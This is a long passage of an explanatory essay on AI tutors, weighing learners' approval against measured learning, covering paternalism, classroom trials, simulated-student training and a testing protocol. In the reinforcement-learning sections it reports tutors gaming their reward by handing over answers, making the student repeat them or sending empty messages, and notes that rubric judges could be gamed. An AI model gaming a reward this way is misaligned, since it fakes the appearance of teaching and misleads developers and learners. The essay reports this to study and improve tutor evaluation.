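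We still lack an experiment that trains a tutor on real learners' ratings and then tests the learners without the tutor. Adak and colleagues found that few studies of AI tutors measure human learning at all. The claim that training on approval harms learners therefore relies on combining findings from different settings. Meta's experiment makes it very likely that such training would raise learners' approval. The studies of flattery show that people sometimes approve of replies that serve them badly. But learners sometimes prefer the tutor that does them less harm, and training on the Turkish pupils' ratings might have improved their chatbot.

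Another difficulty is that many people who rate ordinary chatbots are not trying to learn anything. When an office worker asks for a spreadsheet formula, her thumbs-up for a complete answer accurately reflects what she needed. But the same model also answers pupils who paste in homework questions. Training on approval could therefore teach it to give them complete answers even if every pupil were an excellent judge of their own learning, unless the developer separates the two kinds of request or adds a reward that distinguishes between them.

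## Should learners' wishes count when they do not predict learning?

Learners' wishes should count when they concern the learner's own goal, but they should count for less when they rest on a mistaken idea of how to reach it. An office worker who asks for a spreadsheet formula so that she can go home has decided how to spend her evening, and it doesn't matter whether she could write the formula herself tomorrow. A pupil who wants to pass Friday's exam and asks for ten complete solutions is predicting that they will prepare her, and she may be wrong.

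### Goals and methods

Paternalism is interfering with another person's choice for that person's own good. John Stuart Mill argued against it in *On Liberty* (1859), but he allowed a passer-by to pull a man back from an unsafe bridge if there was no time to warn him. The man wants to cross the river without falling in, so pulling him back serves his own goal. If the bridge is merely risky, Mill thought, others should warn him and let him choose.

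The philosopher Gerald Dworkin distinguishes weak paternalism, which overrides a person's choice of means when those means would defeat her own ends, from strong paternalism, which overrides the ends themselves. A tutor that withholds a solution from a pupil who wants to learn percentages is at most weakly paternalistic. A chatbot that made the office worker work out her formula from hints would be strongly paternalistic, because it would replace her goal with its developer's.

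A learner who says "just give me the answer" may believe that being given answers will help her learn, or she may have a goal other than learning. One way to tell is to ask whether she would still want the answer after hearing that pupils who copy solutions tend to do worse in exams. If not, she was wrong about the method, but if she would, she probably wants something other than learning.

Some learners have conflicting wishes. A pupil may know that hints would teach her more and still take the solution because it is late and she is tired. FutureEd's *Math Students May Learn Less Using AI*, a column by the education reporter Jill Barshay, mentions a RAND survey in which students worried that AI was weakening their critical thinking, while more of them admitted using it for schoolwork. If the pupil asked her tutor in the afternoon to hold back answers, the tutor is still following one of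 her wishes when it refuses to give them at ten that evening.

### The case for following approval

Many people who ask for a solution want the solution. Even a student on a course may have spent hours on a problem and need to move on. Jon Cardoso-Silva, who teaches data science at the London School of Economics, built a tutor for his course and studied logs from the 47 of 103 students who shared them. *Do AI course tutors scaffold learning or smooth away the struggle?* (Cardoso-Silva, 2026) reports that use clustered around coursework deadlines and that most messages sought guidance on an assignment or technical support. These preliminary results suggest that the same student may want different things in week two and on the night before a deadline. This argument for counting learners' wishes is about their goals, so evidence about test scores doesn't weaken it.

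Adults may also choose speed over learning. A biology student can reasonably decide to do the minimum in a compulsory statistics course and put her effort into biology. The case is different if other people depend on the learner's skill. A hospital that makes a trainee nurse calculate doses without a chatbot isn't being paternalistic, because it does so to protect patients.

A third argument is that a tutor teaches nothing if learners abandon it. Suppose a guided tutor teaches three marks' worth of mathematics an hour, but pupils use it for only five minutes a week. Over 12 weeks they spend an hour with it and gain three marks. If they instead use a more enjoyable tutor for half an hour a week, they gain six marks, even though it teaches only one mark an hour. This is an argument about methods, and it works only if the popular tutor teaches something. If its users learn less than they would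 have from a textbook, as happened with the answer-giving tutor in Turkey, using it more could do more harm.

Enjoyment might sustain study over months, but there is little evidence that it does. Most trials of AI tutors last a few sessions, and researchers rarely record whether the learners who enjoyed the tutor kept studying. More use does not guarantee more learning either. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) describes a study in American elementary schools in which human tutors encouraged children to use an AI literacy tutor. The children used it more, but their achievement did not rise.

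Teachers and developers can also be wrong about methods. Anyone who overrides a learner's choice of method needs good reason to think the alternative would work better for her, and the evidence on how much help to give is mixed. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions*, examined 14,637 chatbot replies to 203 students in an introductory AI course at an American university. The chatbot's only instruction was to be a helpful assistant. The researchers used the chatbot's underlying language model to sort the replies by how much work they left to the student. It classified 55.2% as complete solutions, 40.3% as explanations of an approach that the student still had to apply, and only 0.3% as hints.

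The students took three exams without the chatbot. Their earlier marks and the kinds of message they had sent explained 12% to 30% of the variation in exam scores. The average level of help they had received explained another 1 to 2 percentage points, and none of the three increases was statistically significant. Students who had received more help tended to score slightly higher on two exams and slightly lower on the third.

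This is weak evidence that complete solutions are harmless. Almost every reply gave an explanation or a solution, so Lee and colleagues could not compare students who got solutions with students who got hints. The students also chose what to ask. But it would be hard to use these data to justify withholding solutions from students.

### When a learner defeats her own purpose

The main argument against following learners' approval is that many learners want to learn but choose ineffective methods. Earlier experiments support this, including some in which students preferred rereading to self-testing. Barshay's column describes what may be the same mistake on a much larger scale. It reports on the June 2026 working paper "Faster Completion, Less Learning", in which Sina Rismanchian of the University of California, Irvine, and researchers at the publisher McGraw Hill analysed millions of records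 from ALEKS, a mathematics platform used by more than four million students a year.

The researchers compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with graphing problems, which she would still have to draw in ALEKS. Between early 2023 and late 2025, the average time spent on a word problem fell by 31% among high-school students and 27% among college students, from about four minutes to less than three. It fell by 9% among middle-school students and hardly at all among fifth graders. Time spent on graphing problems stayed about the same.

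Colleges use ALEKS to place new students in mathematics courses, and many let students practise and then retake the test. After ChatGPT's release, students got more word problems right in unsupervised practice, but on supervised tests the share they got right fell from about 80% to about 60%. Their results on graphing problems did not decline.

These students had a reason to care about the test, since a better result could place them in a higher course. If they used AI to get through the practice, they were probably working against their own goal. The Turkish pupils had more reason to copy, because their practice marks counted towards their grades.

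The researchers could not see whether anyone used AI, and the paper has not been peer reviewed. The graphing results make a general decline in mathematics an unlikely explanation, but they don't rule out a decline specific to word problems caused, for example, by weaker reading. Some students may also have wanted to finish the practice more than they wanted the higher course, and accepted a lower score as a result.

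Many learners are minors, and Mill exempted children from his principle. Schools already override pupils' goals by making them attend. If a pupil cares about her exam, withholding the answer serves her own goal, so her age isn't needed to justify it. Age matters when a 13-year-old says that she doesn't care about percentages and wants to go out. Her parents and teachers know her and have the standing to overrule her. A chatbot company has a much weaker claim, unless the school has asked it to act on the teacher's behalf.

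Being a minor doesn't make a pupil's complaints uninformative, either, since one who calls a guided tutor useless may be stuck.

### What students do when a tutor offers hints

Behaviour might reveal what learners want better than ratings do. *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors* (Neagu, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports on 9,490 tutoring chats from nine collections, though the numbers in its table add up to 9,098. "Scaffolding" is temporary support, such as hints, for a learner who still does the work herself. A language model scored each student's messages for whether she took up the tutor's scaffolding, by answering its question or trying the step it suggested, or did something else. The average score for a chat could range from −1 to +1.

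Uptake averaged between 0.59 and 0.80 in the four collections that researchers use to develop and test tutors, in which language models played many of the students. Only 2,815 of the chats came from chatbots in ordinary use. Two of these chatbots gave hints to university students, whose uptake averaged 0.30 and 0.36. Uptake averaged 0.68 with a third, from Khan Academy, but those chats had been selected as effective examples. Uptake was about zero with two chatbots that had no instructions to teach, though there was little scaffolding to take up.

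A low score is not always bad. A student scores low if she ignores a hint and demands the answer, but also if she ignores it because she has noticed that her real difficulty lies elsewhere. Neagu and colleagues therefore argue that skipping the scaffolding often reflects a mismatch between the scaffolding and the student's goals, and need not harm her learning. They did not test learning, so they cannot say how often skipping does harm it.

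Real pupils who worked with human tutors had an average uptake of 0.76. Neagu and colleagues suggest that students feel accountable to a person but can ignore a chatbot without embarrassment. The human tutors taught school mathematics and the chatbots mostly served university students, so age and subject could also explain the difference in uptake. If the suggestion is right, pupils who go along with a human tutor's questions may not want those questions any more than students who dodge a chatbot's questions do.

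*Adaptive Scaffolding Needs Contingency* (Hou, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared three tutors by having 131 adults write three short Python programs, such as a bus-fare calculator, with a different tutor for each. The answer-giving tutor explained or wrote whatever the learner asked for. The question-only tutor asked questions and supplied content only if the learner gave up or had been stuck for a set number of rounds.

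The third tutor increased its help in steps. Suppose the learner had not decided whether a 9 a.m. bus counted as peak travel. The graduated tutor first named the decision and showed her where to find the answer. If that didn't help, it gave a specific hint, and then a smaller problem of the same kind. After three failed attempts, it made that one decision for her and moved on. When she made progress, it went back to the lightest help.

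| | Answer-giving tutor | Question-only tutor | Graduated tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the learner asked it to do the writing | 51.1% | 23.7% | 50.4% |
| Complete programs it wrote in the chat, per session | 0.84 | 0.19 | 0.89 |
| Messages from the learner, per session | 5.0 | 14.0 | 16.8 |
| Frustration (1 to 5) | 2.02 | 2.73 | 2.44 |

Learners asked the question-only tutor to do the writing half as often as they asked the other tutors, probably because they had found that asking didn't work. The number of requests therefore depends on what a tutor will agree to as well as what its users want.

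The graduated tutor wrote about as many complete programs as the answer-giving tutor, but it asked learners to settle the open decisions first. It received more than three times as many messages. Learners reported more effort and frustration than with the answer-giving tutor, but less frustration than with the question-only tutor. This suggests that many learners who want a program written will still make the decisions behind it if the tutor asks them to.

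Hou and colleagues did not test what participants learned. They also excluded 30 of the 162 participants for not completing all three tasks, so the results may understate how many people a demanding tutor drives away.

### Help that learners can decline

People who take optional help usually differ from those who don't. *LLM-Generated Feedback Supports Learning If Learners Choose to Use It* (Thomas, Borchers and colleagues, 2025) covers 885 college students who were training online to become tutors. In randomly chosen lessons, the trainees could ask a language model for feedback on a written answer. Everyone later saw the recommended answer.

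Offering the feedback did not significantly improve test scores. Trainees who used it scored 0.10 SD higher than the rest, but they may have been keener to begin with. The researchers used behaviour such as the number of attempts to predict who would have asked for feedback, then compared trainees who were similarly likely to ask. After this adjustment, feedback was associated with significantly higher scores in two of the seven lessons, by 0.28 and 0.33 SD. Across all seven lessons, the benefit for likely users was too small to distinguish from zero.

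Of the 332 trainees who rated the feedback, 94% called it helpful. Those who had declined it could not rate it, so a developer who read only the ratings would have missed the largest group. According to the paper's table, trainees used the feedback in 568 lessons and went without it in 1,103 lessons where it was offered, though the paper's text gives roughly the reverse proportion. Some of the trainees who went without it had asked for it but received nothing because of a technical fault.

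If the feedback did help those who chose it, wanting help may be a sign that a learner will use it well. Forcing it on everyone might then produce smaller average gains than it did for volunteers.

### What low use of guided tutors shows

In 2023 Khan Academy, a non-profit that offers free online lessons, launched Khanmigo, an AI tutor that holds back answers and asks questions. Its founder, Sal Khan, predicted a revolution in learning. In April 2026 he told the education news site Chalkbeat that Khanmigo had been "a non-event" for many students, who "just didn't use it much". *Why Sal Khan's AI revolution hasn't happened yet, according to Sal Khan* (Barnum, 2026) reports that he compared it to sitting at the back of a classroom and waiting for pupils to ask for help, which most would not do.

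Oreopoulos and Low measured this in a two-year randomised trial in 18 middle schools in Tennessee. Pupils who were behind in mathematics already attended daily remedial sessions. In randomly chosen grades, they spent these sessions practising on Khan Academy, with Khanmigo one click away. Pupils in the other grades continued with their usual remedial work, which often included other software.

Nearly all the pupils (96%) messaged Khanmigo at least once, but the median pupil did so on only a third of the days she practised and in 17% of the exercise sessions in which she made a mistake. Most messages were one- or two-word answers or clicks on suggested prompts, and 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Chalkbeat reported that many pupils went off topic or tried to persuade Khanmigo to give them the correct answers.

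Over a school year, mathematics scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 SD more than in the other grades, about what earlier research would predict for Khan Academy practice without AI. Khan's *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy* emphasises the larger estimate of 0.14 SD for pupils who took part for a full year. That figure describes the whole programme, including the practice exercises, so it doesn't show that Khanmigo contributed.

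The trial shows that offering a guided tutor is not enough, even in compulsory sessions with a teacher present. It didn't test whether pupils would have preferred a chatbot that gave answers freely, because no group had one. Pupils may have disliked Khanmigo's questions, disliked typing, or not known what to ask. Some probably did not want to do remedial mathematics with any tutor. Barnum reports Khan's view that AI doesn't necessarily give pupils the motivation or knowledge they need to ask questions.

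Low use also does not show that a tutor fails when pupils do use it. In the literacy study mentioned by Oreopoulos and Low, schools expected two 30-minute sessions, but children averaged about two minutes a week with the tutor in one district and five in another, according to LA School Report. Carly Robinson, one of the researchers, told Chalkbeat (*Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem*, 2026) that they "never really got close enough to the dosage needed to find out" whether it worked. But if children could not tolerate more than five minutes of it, that would be a fault in the tutor, even if it taught the few who persisted well.

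### Ways to respect both

A chatbot could begin by asking, "Do you want to learn this, or just get it done?" The question takes seconds to answer, and an adult who picks the second option can have the solution. Compared with a thumbs-up, the answer better separates users' goals from their beliefs about which methods work. It is less reliable when a teacher has set the work, because pupils soon learn which reply gets them the solution. A tutor could also use what it knows about the situation, such as how long the learner has been trying or how close the deadline is, as Neagu and colleagues recommend.

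Another approach is a study mode that the user can switch off. In July 2025, OpenAI added one to ChatGPT that replies with questions and hints. Learners who want guidance can choose it, and it isn't imposed on anyone else. But learners who misjudge which methods help them learn may be the most likely to turn it off. Hou and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Amanpreet Kapoor and others in which half the students switched off a teaching assistant's optional guardrails.

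Changing the default may not help much. Midway through the last year of the Tennessee trial, Khan Academy made Khanmigo open automatically when an exercise loaded, and the share of sessions in which pupils sent a message did not detectably change. But opening a chat window is a small nudge, and a mode that starts with hints whenever a pupil asks for help could have a larger effect.

A teacher could also control the switch. Pupils could open another chatbot at home, so a locked mode works best in class, or if the teacher explains why she locked it. Mill's advice about the risky bridge applies to older students. A tutor could warn them that copied solutions may leave them unprepared for the exam, and then give the solution if they still want it.

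A tutor could also give the full answer only after the learner has made an attempt. In the fence experiment, the Socratic tutor gave it after six of its own replies, and the graduated tutor gave it one decision at a time. Learners who mainly want the answer still get it a few minutes later, and those who want to learn have first tried to recall the method. The learner must be able to make the attempt. Developers must also decide what counts as one, because a pupil can type anything to get the answer. In the experiment by Hou and colleagues, a reply about the wrong decision was a poor sign that the learner could go on with less help, even when it was long and detailed, while a brief reply about the right decision was usually enough.

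This rule is a poor one for the office worker, who would find it absurd to have to attempt a formula before receiving one. Developers' published guidelines for their models try to distinguish her from the pupil. Under the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026, Claude should consider users' long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection, so someone who asks for code need not receive a programming lesson unless she has said that she wants to improve her skills. In an example from OpenAI's Model Spec, an operator has told a model acting as a mathematics tutor not to give answers outright. If a student tells it to ignore that instruction and solve the problem, it should continue to guide her.

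Anthropic's test of endorsement on reflection is close to the distinction between goals and methods, since it depends on what the user would want if she understood the consequences. The model usually has to guess this, because a pasted homework question looks the same whether it comes from a pupil preparing for an exam or a parent checking a child's work. In OpenAI's example, the model doesn't have to guess because the operator, such as a school, decides in advance. That protects pupils only when they use the school's tutor, and a pupil who finds it tiresome can paste the same question into an ordinary chatbot.

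## What could be measured instead of approval?

A developer could test learners without the tutor, ideally a week or more after the session. Few do, because one training run can take tens of thousands of conversations, and testing real learners is slow and expensive. Developers more often test a simulated student or have a language model score the teaching. Both cost less, but a tutor can do well on either without teaching a person anything. Developers could also keep collecting ratings but ask for them later, after learners have tried to work alone.

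### Simulated students

In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025) trained a tutor, TutorRL, in conversations with a language model that played the student. Each conversation covered one mathematics problem. Afterwards the student model tried the same problem several times with the conversation still in view, and the tutor's reward was the share of correct attempts.

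Because a tutor could earn that reward simply by stating the answer, the researchers also had language models judge each conversation, and subtracted a penalty, λ, if any judge found that the tutor had given away the solution or been unhelpful:

reward = share of attempts correct − λ (only if a judge rejects the conversation)

Suppose the student model gets 90% of its attempts right after being told the solution and 50% right after hints. If the penalty λ is 0.3, the reward is 0.6 for telling and 0.5 for hinting, so training favours telling. If λ is 0.5, the reward for telling falls to 0.4 and training favours hinting. The right penalty depends on how much telling helps, so developers have to try several values.

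The researchers did this and tested the resulting tutors on 500 new problems. The table gives four of their versions.

| Penalty λ | Rise in the student model's success rate | Conversations in which the tutor gave away the solution |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.2 points | 89.5% |
| 0.5 | 30.9 points | 25.1% |
| 0.75 | 25.3 points | 10.6% |
| 1.5 | 21.2 points | 5.4% |

The student model improved most with the tutor that nearly always gave the solution away. A developer who looked only at success rates would have chosen that tutor, much as practice scores might mislead a teacher. Larger penalties mostly reduced both the student's improvement and the rate at which the tutor gave away solutions, but that rate was higher with a penalty of 1 (18.4%) than with 0.75.

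Macina and colleagues changed the test instead, in a system called EDUARDO. Their simulated student was Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model that they kept unchanged while training the tutor. They told it to act as a student but not to pretend to be confused, so its mistakes were real. The tutor didn't have the solution either, and had to solve the problem and work out what the student had misunderstood.

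The student model's final test used a rewritten version of the tutored problem. In one case, the tutor helped the student find the sum of the prime factors of 85,085, which is 53, and the test problem was to find the sum of the prime factors of 34,034, which is 50. Before tutoring, the researchers had the student attempt each rewritten problem 16 times to measure how often it could already solve it. After the conversation, they replaced each of the tutor's messages with "(hidden)", kept the student's messages, and had the student attempt the rewritten problem another 16 times.

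The reward was the normalised gain, which is the improvement as a fraction of the largest improvement possible, so a rise from 4 to 8 correct attempts out of 16 gave a reward of about 0.33. When the reward was positive, long replies reduced it, which kept the tutor from lecturing.

A conversation also had to pass two checks, called gates. Another language model voted three times on each, and a conversation that failed either scored −0.2 however much the student had gained. A tutor failed the correctness gate if it made a false statement, told the student that a wrong step was right, or left a mistake uncorrected. It failed the handover gate if it gave the final answer first, named the key method before the student had tried anything, or set out every step except the arithmetic. Asking "what do you get when you factor out x?" counted as giving the step away.

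### Why hiding the tutor's words was not enough

Macina and colleagues tested whether the handover gate is still needed when a tutor can no longer benefit from stating the answer. They retrained the smallest version of EDUARDO with one part removed at a time.

| Version | Simulated gain on the rewritten problem | Conversations in which the tutor handed over the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.25 | 31% |
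| Without the two gates | 0.23 | 61% |
| Trained on the original problem instead of a rewritten one | 0.23 | 47% |

Without the gates, the tutor gave away the solution in 61% of conversations, and the simulated student gained about as much as before. With the tutor's words hidden, giving the solution no longer earned a higher reward than hinting, but nothing penalized it. Reinforcement learning changes a behavior only if the behavior affects the reward, so a model that already tends to give answers will keep giving them.

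The simulated gain stayed the same partly because the student's own messages remained visible. If the tutor states a method and the student writes it down, the student can use it on the rewritten problem. Macina and colleagues found that the gain levelled off at about 0.24 whether the student worked out the solution or copied it. The student's own attempts also produced much of the gain. TutorRL gave the student the solution in 83% of these conversations, and the student still gained 0.13. The model it was built from did so in 93%, and the student gained 0.14.

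Copying and working something out are very different for a pupil, as the Turkish trial suggests, but nearly the same for this simulated student. Its underlying model never changes, so the test shows only whether the text in front of it contains something useful. The student also can't forget anything, so testing it a week later would make no difference.

Developers have to watch for other ways of earning the reward. During development, some tutors told the student the answer and asked it to repeat it, which put the answer in the messages that stayed visible. Others sent messages with no content and collected the reward for what the student could do alone. The researchers found these tricks by reading conversations and having a separate judge estimate how much of the work the student had done. The correctness gate now also rejects a tutor that makes the student repeat its words.

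The largest version of EDUARDO raised the simulated gain to 0.29, from 0.22 for the same model before training. It still handed over the solution in 9% of conversations. In conversations with a different simulated student, requests for the student to justify their reasoning rose from 9% to 22% of its teaching moves. But it stopped asking students to work independently, because each training conversation covered one problem and letting the student work alone was never rewarded before the test. Pupils who will sit an exam alone need that practice.

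Macina and colleagues did not test human learners. They also removed each part only once, on one size of model, so the small differences in the table may not recur, though the large one, between 31% and 61%, is more likely to.

Teachers who examined other simulated students found their attentiveness, language and emotions unrealistic, according to Adak and colleagues. A simulated student that never gets bored will make a tedious tutor look good. If developers use similar models as the student and the judge, both may also miss the same problems.

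### Scores for good teaching

Developers can also ask whether a conversation looks like good teaching. Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PEARL*, trained a tutor on the scores of a language model that read whole conversations with a simulated student. It scored eight things:

- whether the tutor was accurate
- whether it kept the answer back
- whether it finished the problem
- whether it avoided overloading the student
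- whether it guided her with questions
- whether it got her to reflect on her own thinking
- whether it adapted to her
- whether it supported her emotionally

An unfinished conversation scored zero on everything, and long conversations lost part of their reward. The researchers put the eight scores on a common scale before averaging them, because otherwise the scores that varied most would have dominated the training.

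Their simulated student was more elaborate than EDUARDO's. The program kept a list of the skills each problem needed and which of them the student had mastered, and updated it during the conversation. Separate settings controlled traits such as perseverance and attention, so the researchers could give the tutor a keen student who knew little or a distracted one who knew a lot.

A different language model then scored the finished tutor. The tutor's average rose from 69.1 to 84.2 out of 100, mostly because it gave away fewer answers and prompted more reflection. Its reflection score rose from 37.0 to 82.6, while its score for guiding with questions rose only from 73.1 to 77.3. Chang and colleagues report that teachers also rated PEARL above other open tutoring systems when they compared conversations without knowing which tutor had produced them.

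These scores don't clearly show which tutor is best. Google's Gemini 3 Flash averaged 90.4 across eight equally weighted scores, but only 57.8 for reflection. If reflection counted for more than about 30% of the total instead of 12.5%, PEARL would score higher. How much reflection should count depends on how much it helps learners, which a rubric can't show. A tutor could also raise its reflection score by ending every message with "How do you know?", even when the student had nothing to explain.

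Judges can disagree even about whether a tutor gave away the solution. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues reported that an ordinary open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, gave away the solution in 29% of conversations. Macina and colleagues reported 93% for the same model on similar problems. The two groups used different judges, instructions and tests, so both figures could be right. But a developer could halve a tutor's measured rate of giving away solutions just by changing the definition.

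Counting things in the transcript avoids some of these problems. In *TeachLM*, Perczel, Chow and Demszky (2025) used over 100,000 hours of one-to-one sessions from Polygence, a tutoring company where two of them work. They trained a simulated student on the students' side of the conversations and a tutor on the tutors' side. With their tutor, the simulated student did twice the share of the talking that it did with ordinary models, and conversations were 50% longer. These figures are easy to check, but a tutor could get a student talking by asking about her weekend, and a long conversation can be a sign that she is stuck.

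### Tests of real learners

To measure learning, *StudentBench* gave 2,383 adults, most aged 18 to 24, a 27-question GRE test in mathematics or verbal reasoning in summer 2026, then five minutes to review their mistakes. The researchers randomly assigned them to an hour with one of 13 AI tutors, an hour with a human tutor on a video call, or an hour of videos unrelated to the GRE. Everyone then took a second test with new questions on the same skills. The researchers swapped the order of the two tests for about half the participants, so that an easier second test wouldn't be mistaken for learning.

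The group that watched the videos improved by 7.8 percentage points. Participants with an AI tutor gained 6.2 points more than this group, and those with a human tutor gained 7.0 points more. The AI tutors' advantage equaled between one and two extra correct answers out of 27. Without the video group, the researchers might have credited the tutors with improvement that came from reviewing mistakes or getting used to the test.

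The researchers would call AI and human tutoring equivalent only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference fell within a margin of 0.25 SD, or 4.1 points. The interval ran from 2.2 points worse for the AI tutors to 1.0 point better, so the two met that standard. Failing to detect a difference would not have been enough, because a small trial can easily miss a real one.

That margin is generous, because a tutor could lose more than half of the human tutors' 7-point advantage over the videos and still be within it. The actual interval is narrower, but it combines mathematics, where the result met the standard, with verbal reasoning, where it did not. Each subject had only nine human tutors, and a simpler analysis that ignored participants' starting scores didn't establish equivalence in either subject. The trial is good evidence that AI tutoring beat no tutoring, but weaker evidence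 that it matched these human tutors.

### Did preferences track the gains?

For *StudentBench*, 51 experts compared lesson plans without knowing which model had written them. They clearly preferred some models' plans to others, but the trial detected no differences in learning among the 12 AI tutors that taught both subjects. The experts liked the plans by Anthropic's Opus models. Learners taught by Opus 4.8 at its highest reasoning setting had the largest average gain, 16.0 points, while those taught by Opus 5 came tenth with 12.6.

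Each tutor taught only about 160 participants, so its average gain was uncertain by more than two points either way. The experts may have been right about differences the trial was too small to detect. They also judged the tutors' plans, while participants learned from an hour of conversation, where a tutor with an excellent plan could still be slow or hard to follow.

A checklist of teaching habits was no better at predicting learning gains. The researchers counted how many of six habits from education research appeared in each conversation, such as asking the student to explain or inviting her to try a problem early. Human tutors showed the fewest, about 61% on average, but only three of the 12 AI tutors had larger learning gains. People speak differently from how they type, which may account for much of the low score, and the researchers say they haven't shown that the six habits predict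 learning.

Before the second test, participants with an AI tutor also answered the question "How helpful was your tutor conversation for your learning?" on a five-point scale, so they were judging by how the hour had felt. The tutors produced such similar gains that it would be nearly impossible to check whether these ratings rank the tutors correctly. But each of the 2,139 sessions has both a rating and a gain, which is enough to estimate how well ratings predict gains among users of the same tutor.

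The trial gives developers little reason to choose a tutor by how many messages its students send. In mathematics, participants who sent more messages got more practice problems right, and those who got more right had larger learning gains. But across the 12 tutors, the number of messages was only weakly related to the average gain (correlation 0.20), and with so few tutors that could be chance.

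### What testing people costs

*StudentBench* paid each participant $50 for a session of up to two and a half hours, or about $123,000 for the sessions in its analysis. EDUARDO needed about 25,600 conversations for one training run, which took 10 to 12 hours on eight graphics processors, plus more processors to run the student and the judge. At $50 each, that many human sessions would cost about $1.3 million. So developers can afford to test a finished tutor on people but would struggle to train one that way.

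Tests of people can mislead too. A tutor could spend the hour on exam tricks, so the researchers kept the second test from both the AI and the human tutors. Leaving out people who gave up can also inflate a tutor's results. *StudentBench* excluded participants who sent fewer than three messages or attempted fewer than five practice answers, which removed 3% to 15% of otherwise eligible sessions, depending on the tutor. Restoring them barely changed the comparison with human tutors, but a company that didn't check could make a boring tutor look effective.

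The second test came straight after the tutoring, so nobody knows what participants remembered a month later. The researchers say a longer study would have cost more and that newer models might have replaced the tutors before it finished. But Adak and colleagues describe a five-month trial in high schools in which an AI system chose each pupil's practice problems. Those pupils did better on a final exam, taken without help, than pupils who had worked through a fixed sequence.

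### Asking for ratings later

Ratings are much easier to collect than test results, and a developer could make them better informed by asking for them after learners have taken a test without help. That isn't always enough, since the Turkish pupils gave their ratings after an exam and still showed no clear sign of noticing the harm.

Showing pupils their marks before they give a rating might help more. Even then, a pupil who got five out of ten wouldn't know what she would have scored with another tutor, and might blame herself or the test. A developer could have her study one topic with each of two tutors and then show her both marks. A teacher could compare rereading and self-testing in the same way.

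Waiting also has drawbacks. Fewer people answer a survey a week later, and those who do are probably keener than the rest. A late rating is harder to train on, because the developer must work out which of 30 replies led to it. Adak and colleagues describe this trade-off in training generally. Frequent scores for single replies are easy to train on but easy to game, while later outcomes are closer to learning but noisier.

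Liang and colleagues proposed in 2025 that developers simulate hindsight. A language model writes a plausible account of what happens after someone follows the AI's advice, and the rater reads it before judging the advice. The proposal was not specific to tutors, but it could be applied to them. If the chatbot offered a pupil a full solution and a hint, she would read a simulated account in which she took the full solution and was stuck the next day, and she might choose the hint.

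The model now predicts the pupil's learning, so she no longer has to. If it predicts that pupils will remember whatever they read, it will describe a successful test, and she will still choose the solution. Before relying on this method, a developer would need to compare the predicted outcomes with real test results, at least for a sample of pupils.

### A protocol for a tutoring product

Suppose a company wants to replace its mathematics tutor with a version that gives fuller explanations, and early users like the new version. The company could compare the two as follows.

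1. Before collecting any data, the company writes down how it will decide and gives a copy to someone outside the team.
2. It recruits 800 pupils who are about to study percentages, and each takes a ten-question test without help.
3. It randomly assigns 400 pupils to each version. If classmates are likely to share what their tutors tell them, it assigns whole classes and recruits more pupils.
4. At the end of the session, pupils rate how helpful the tutor was and predict how many of ten similar questions they will get right next week on their own.
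5. A week later, they take a supervised near-transfer test without the tutor, notes or a chatbot. The people who write it have not seen the tutors' conversations.
6. The company includes every pupil it assigned, even those who stopped using the tutor, and tries to test those who were absent.
7. It reports the differences in ratings and in test scores side by side, each with a confidence interval.

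If marks on the two tests correlate at about 0.7, a comparison of 400 pupils with 400 others will estimate the difference in scores to within about 0.1 SD either way. Assigning whole classes would make the estimate less precise. The company could use this rule:

| 95% confidence interval for the new version's effect on test scores | Decision |
|---|---|
| Entirely above zero | Adopt the new version, even if its ratings are lower |
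| Includes zero and rules out a loss of 0.15 SD or more | Choose the version with the higher ratings |
| Includes zero but also a loss of 0.15 SD or more | Keep the current version and test more pupils |
| Entirely below zero | Keep the current version, even if the new one's ratings are higher |

The limit of 0.15 SD is a judgement about how much learning the company would risk for a more popular tutor. The margin of 0.25 SD in *StudentBench* would be too wide here. The answer-giving chatbot in Turkey lowered exam scores by about 0.2 SD, and with enough pupils a loss of that size could pass as equivalent. (The two trials calculated their SDs differently, so the comparison is rough.)

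Suppose pupils rate the new version 0.30 SD higher than the current one but score 0.18 SD lower a week later (interval 0.28 to 0.08 lower). Pupils using the new version expected to get 7.5 questions right and got 5.1, while those using the current version expected 6.4 and got 5.5. The company keeps the current version. The new one may have been more popular because its users overestimated their scores by more than twice as much.

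Suppose a different update gives more hints, and pupils rate it 0.20 SD lower but score 0.15 SD higher, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.25. The company adopts it but still reads the complaints. If they come mostly from pupils who answered few of the tutor's questions, the company may be able to give those pupils more help without losing the gain for the rest. It would then have to test the revised tutor, because fixing a complaint could remove what made the tutor effective.

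This trial compares only two versions of one tutor, and both could be worse than a textbook. Adding 400 pupils who practise without AI would show whether they are.

The company can't do this for every small update. It could run the full trial for major versions and use simulated students, rubrics and ratings in between. Each full trial would also show whether the version that did best on those measures was the one that taught students the most. After ten or so trials, the company would have a rough idea of how often its users' ratings and test scores favor the same version, and so how far to trust a rise in ratings when it has no time to run a test.
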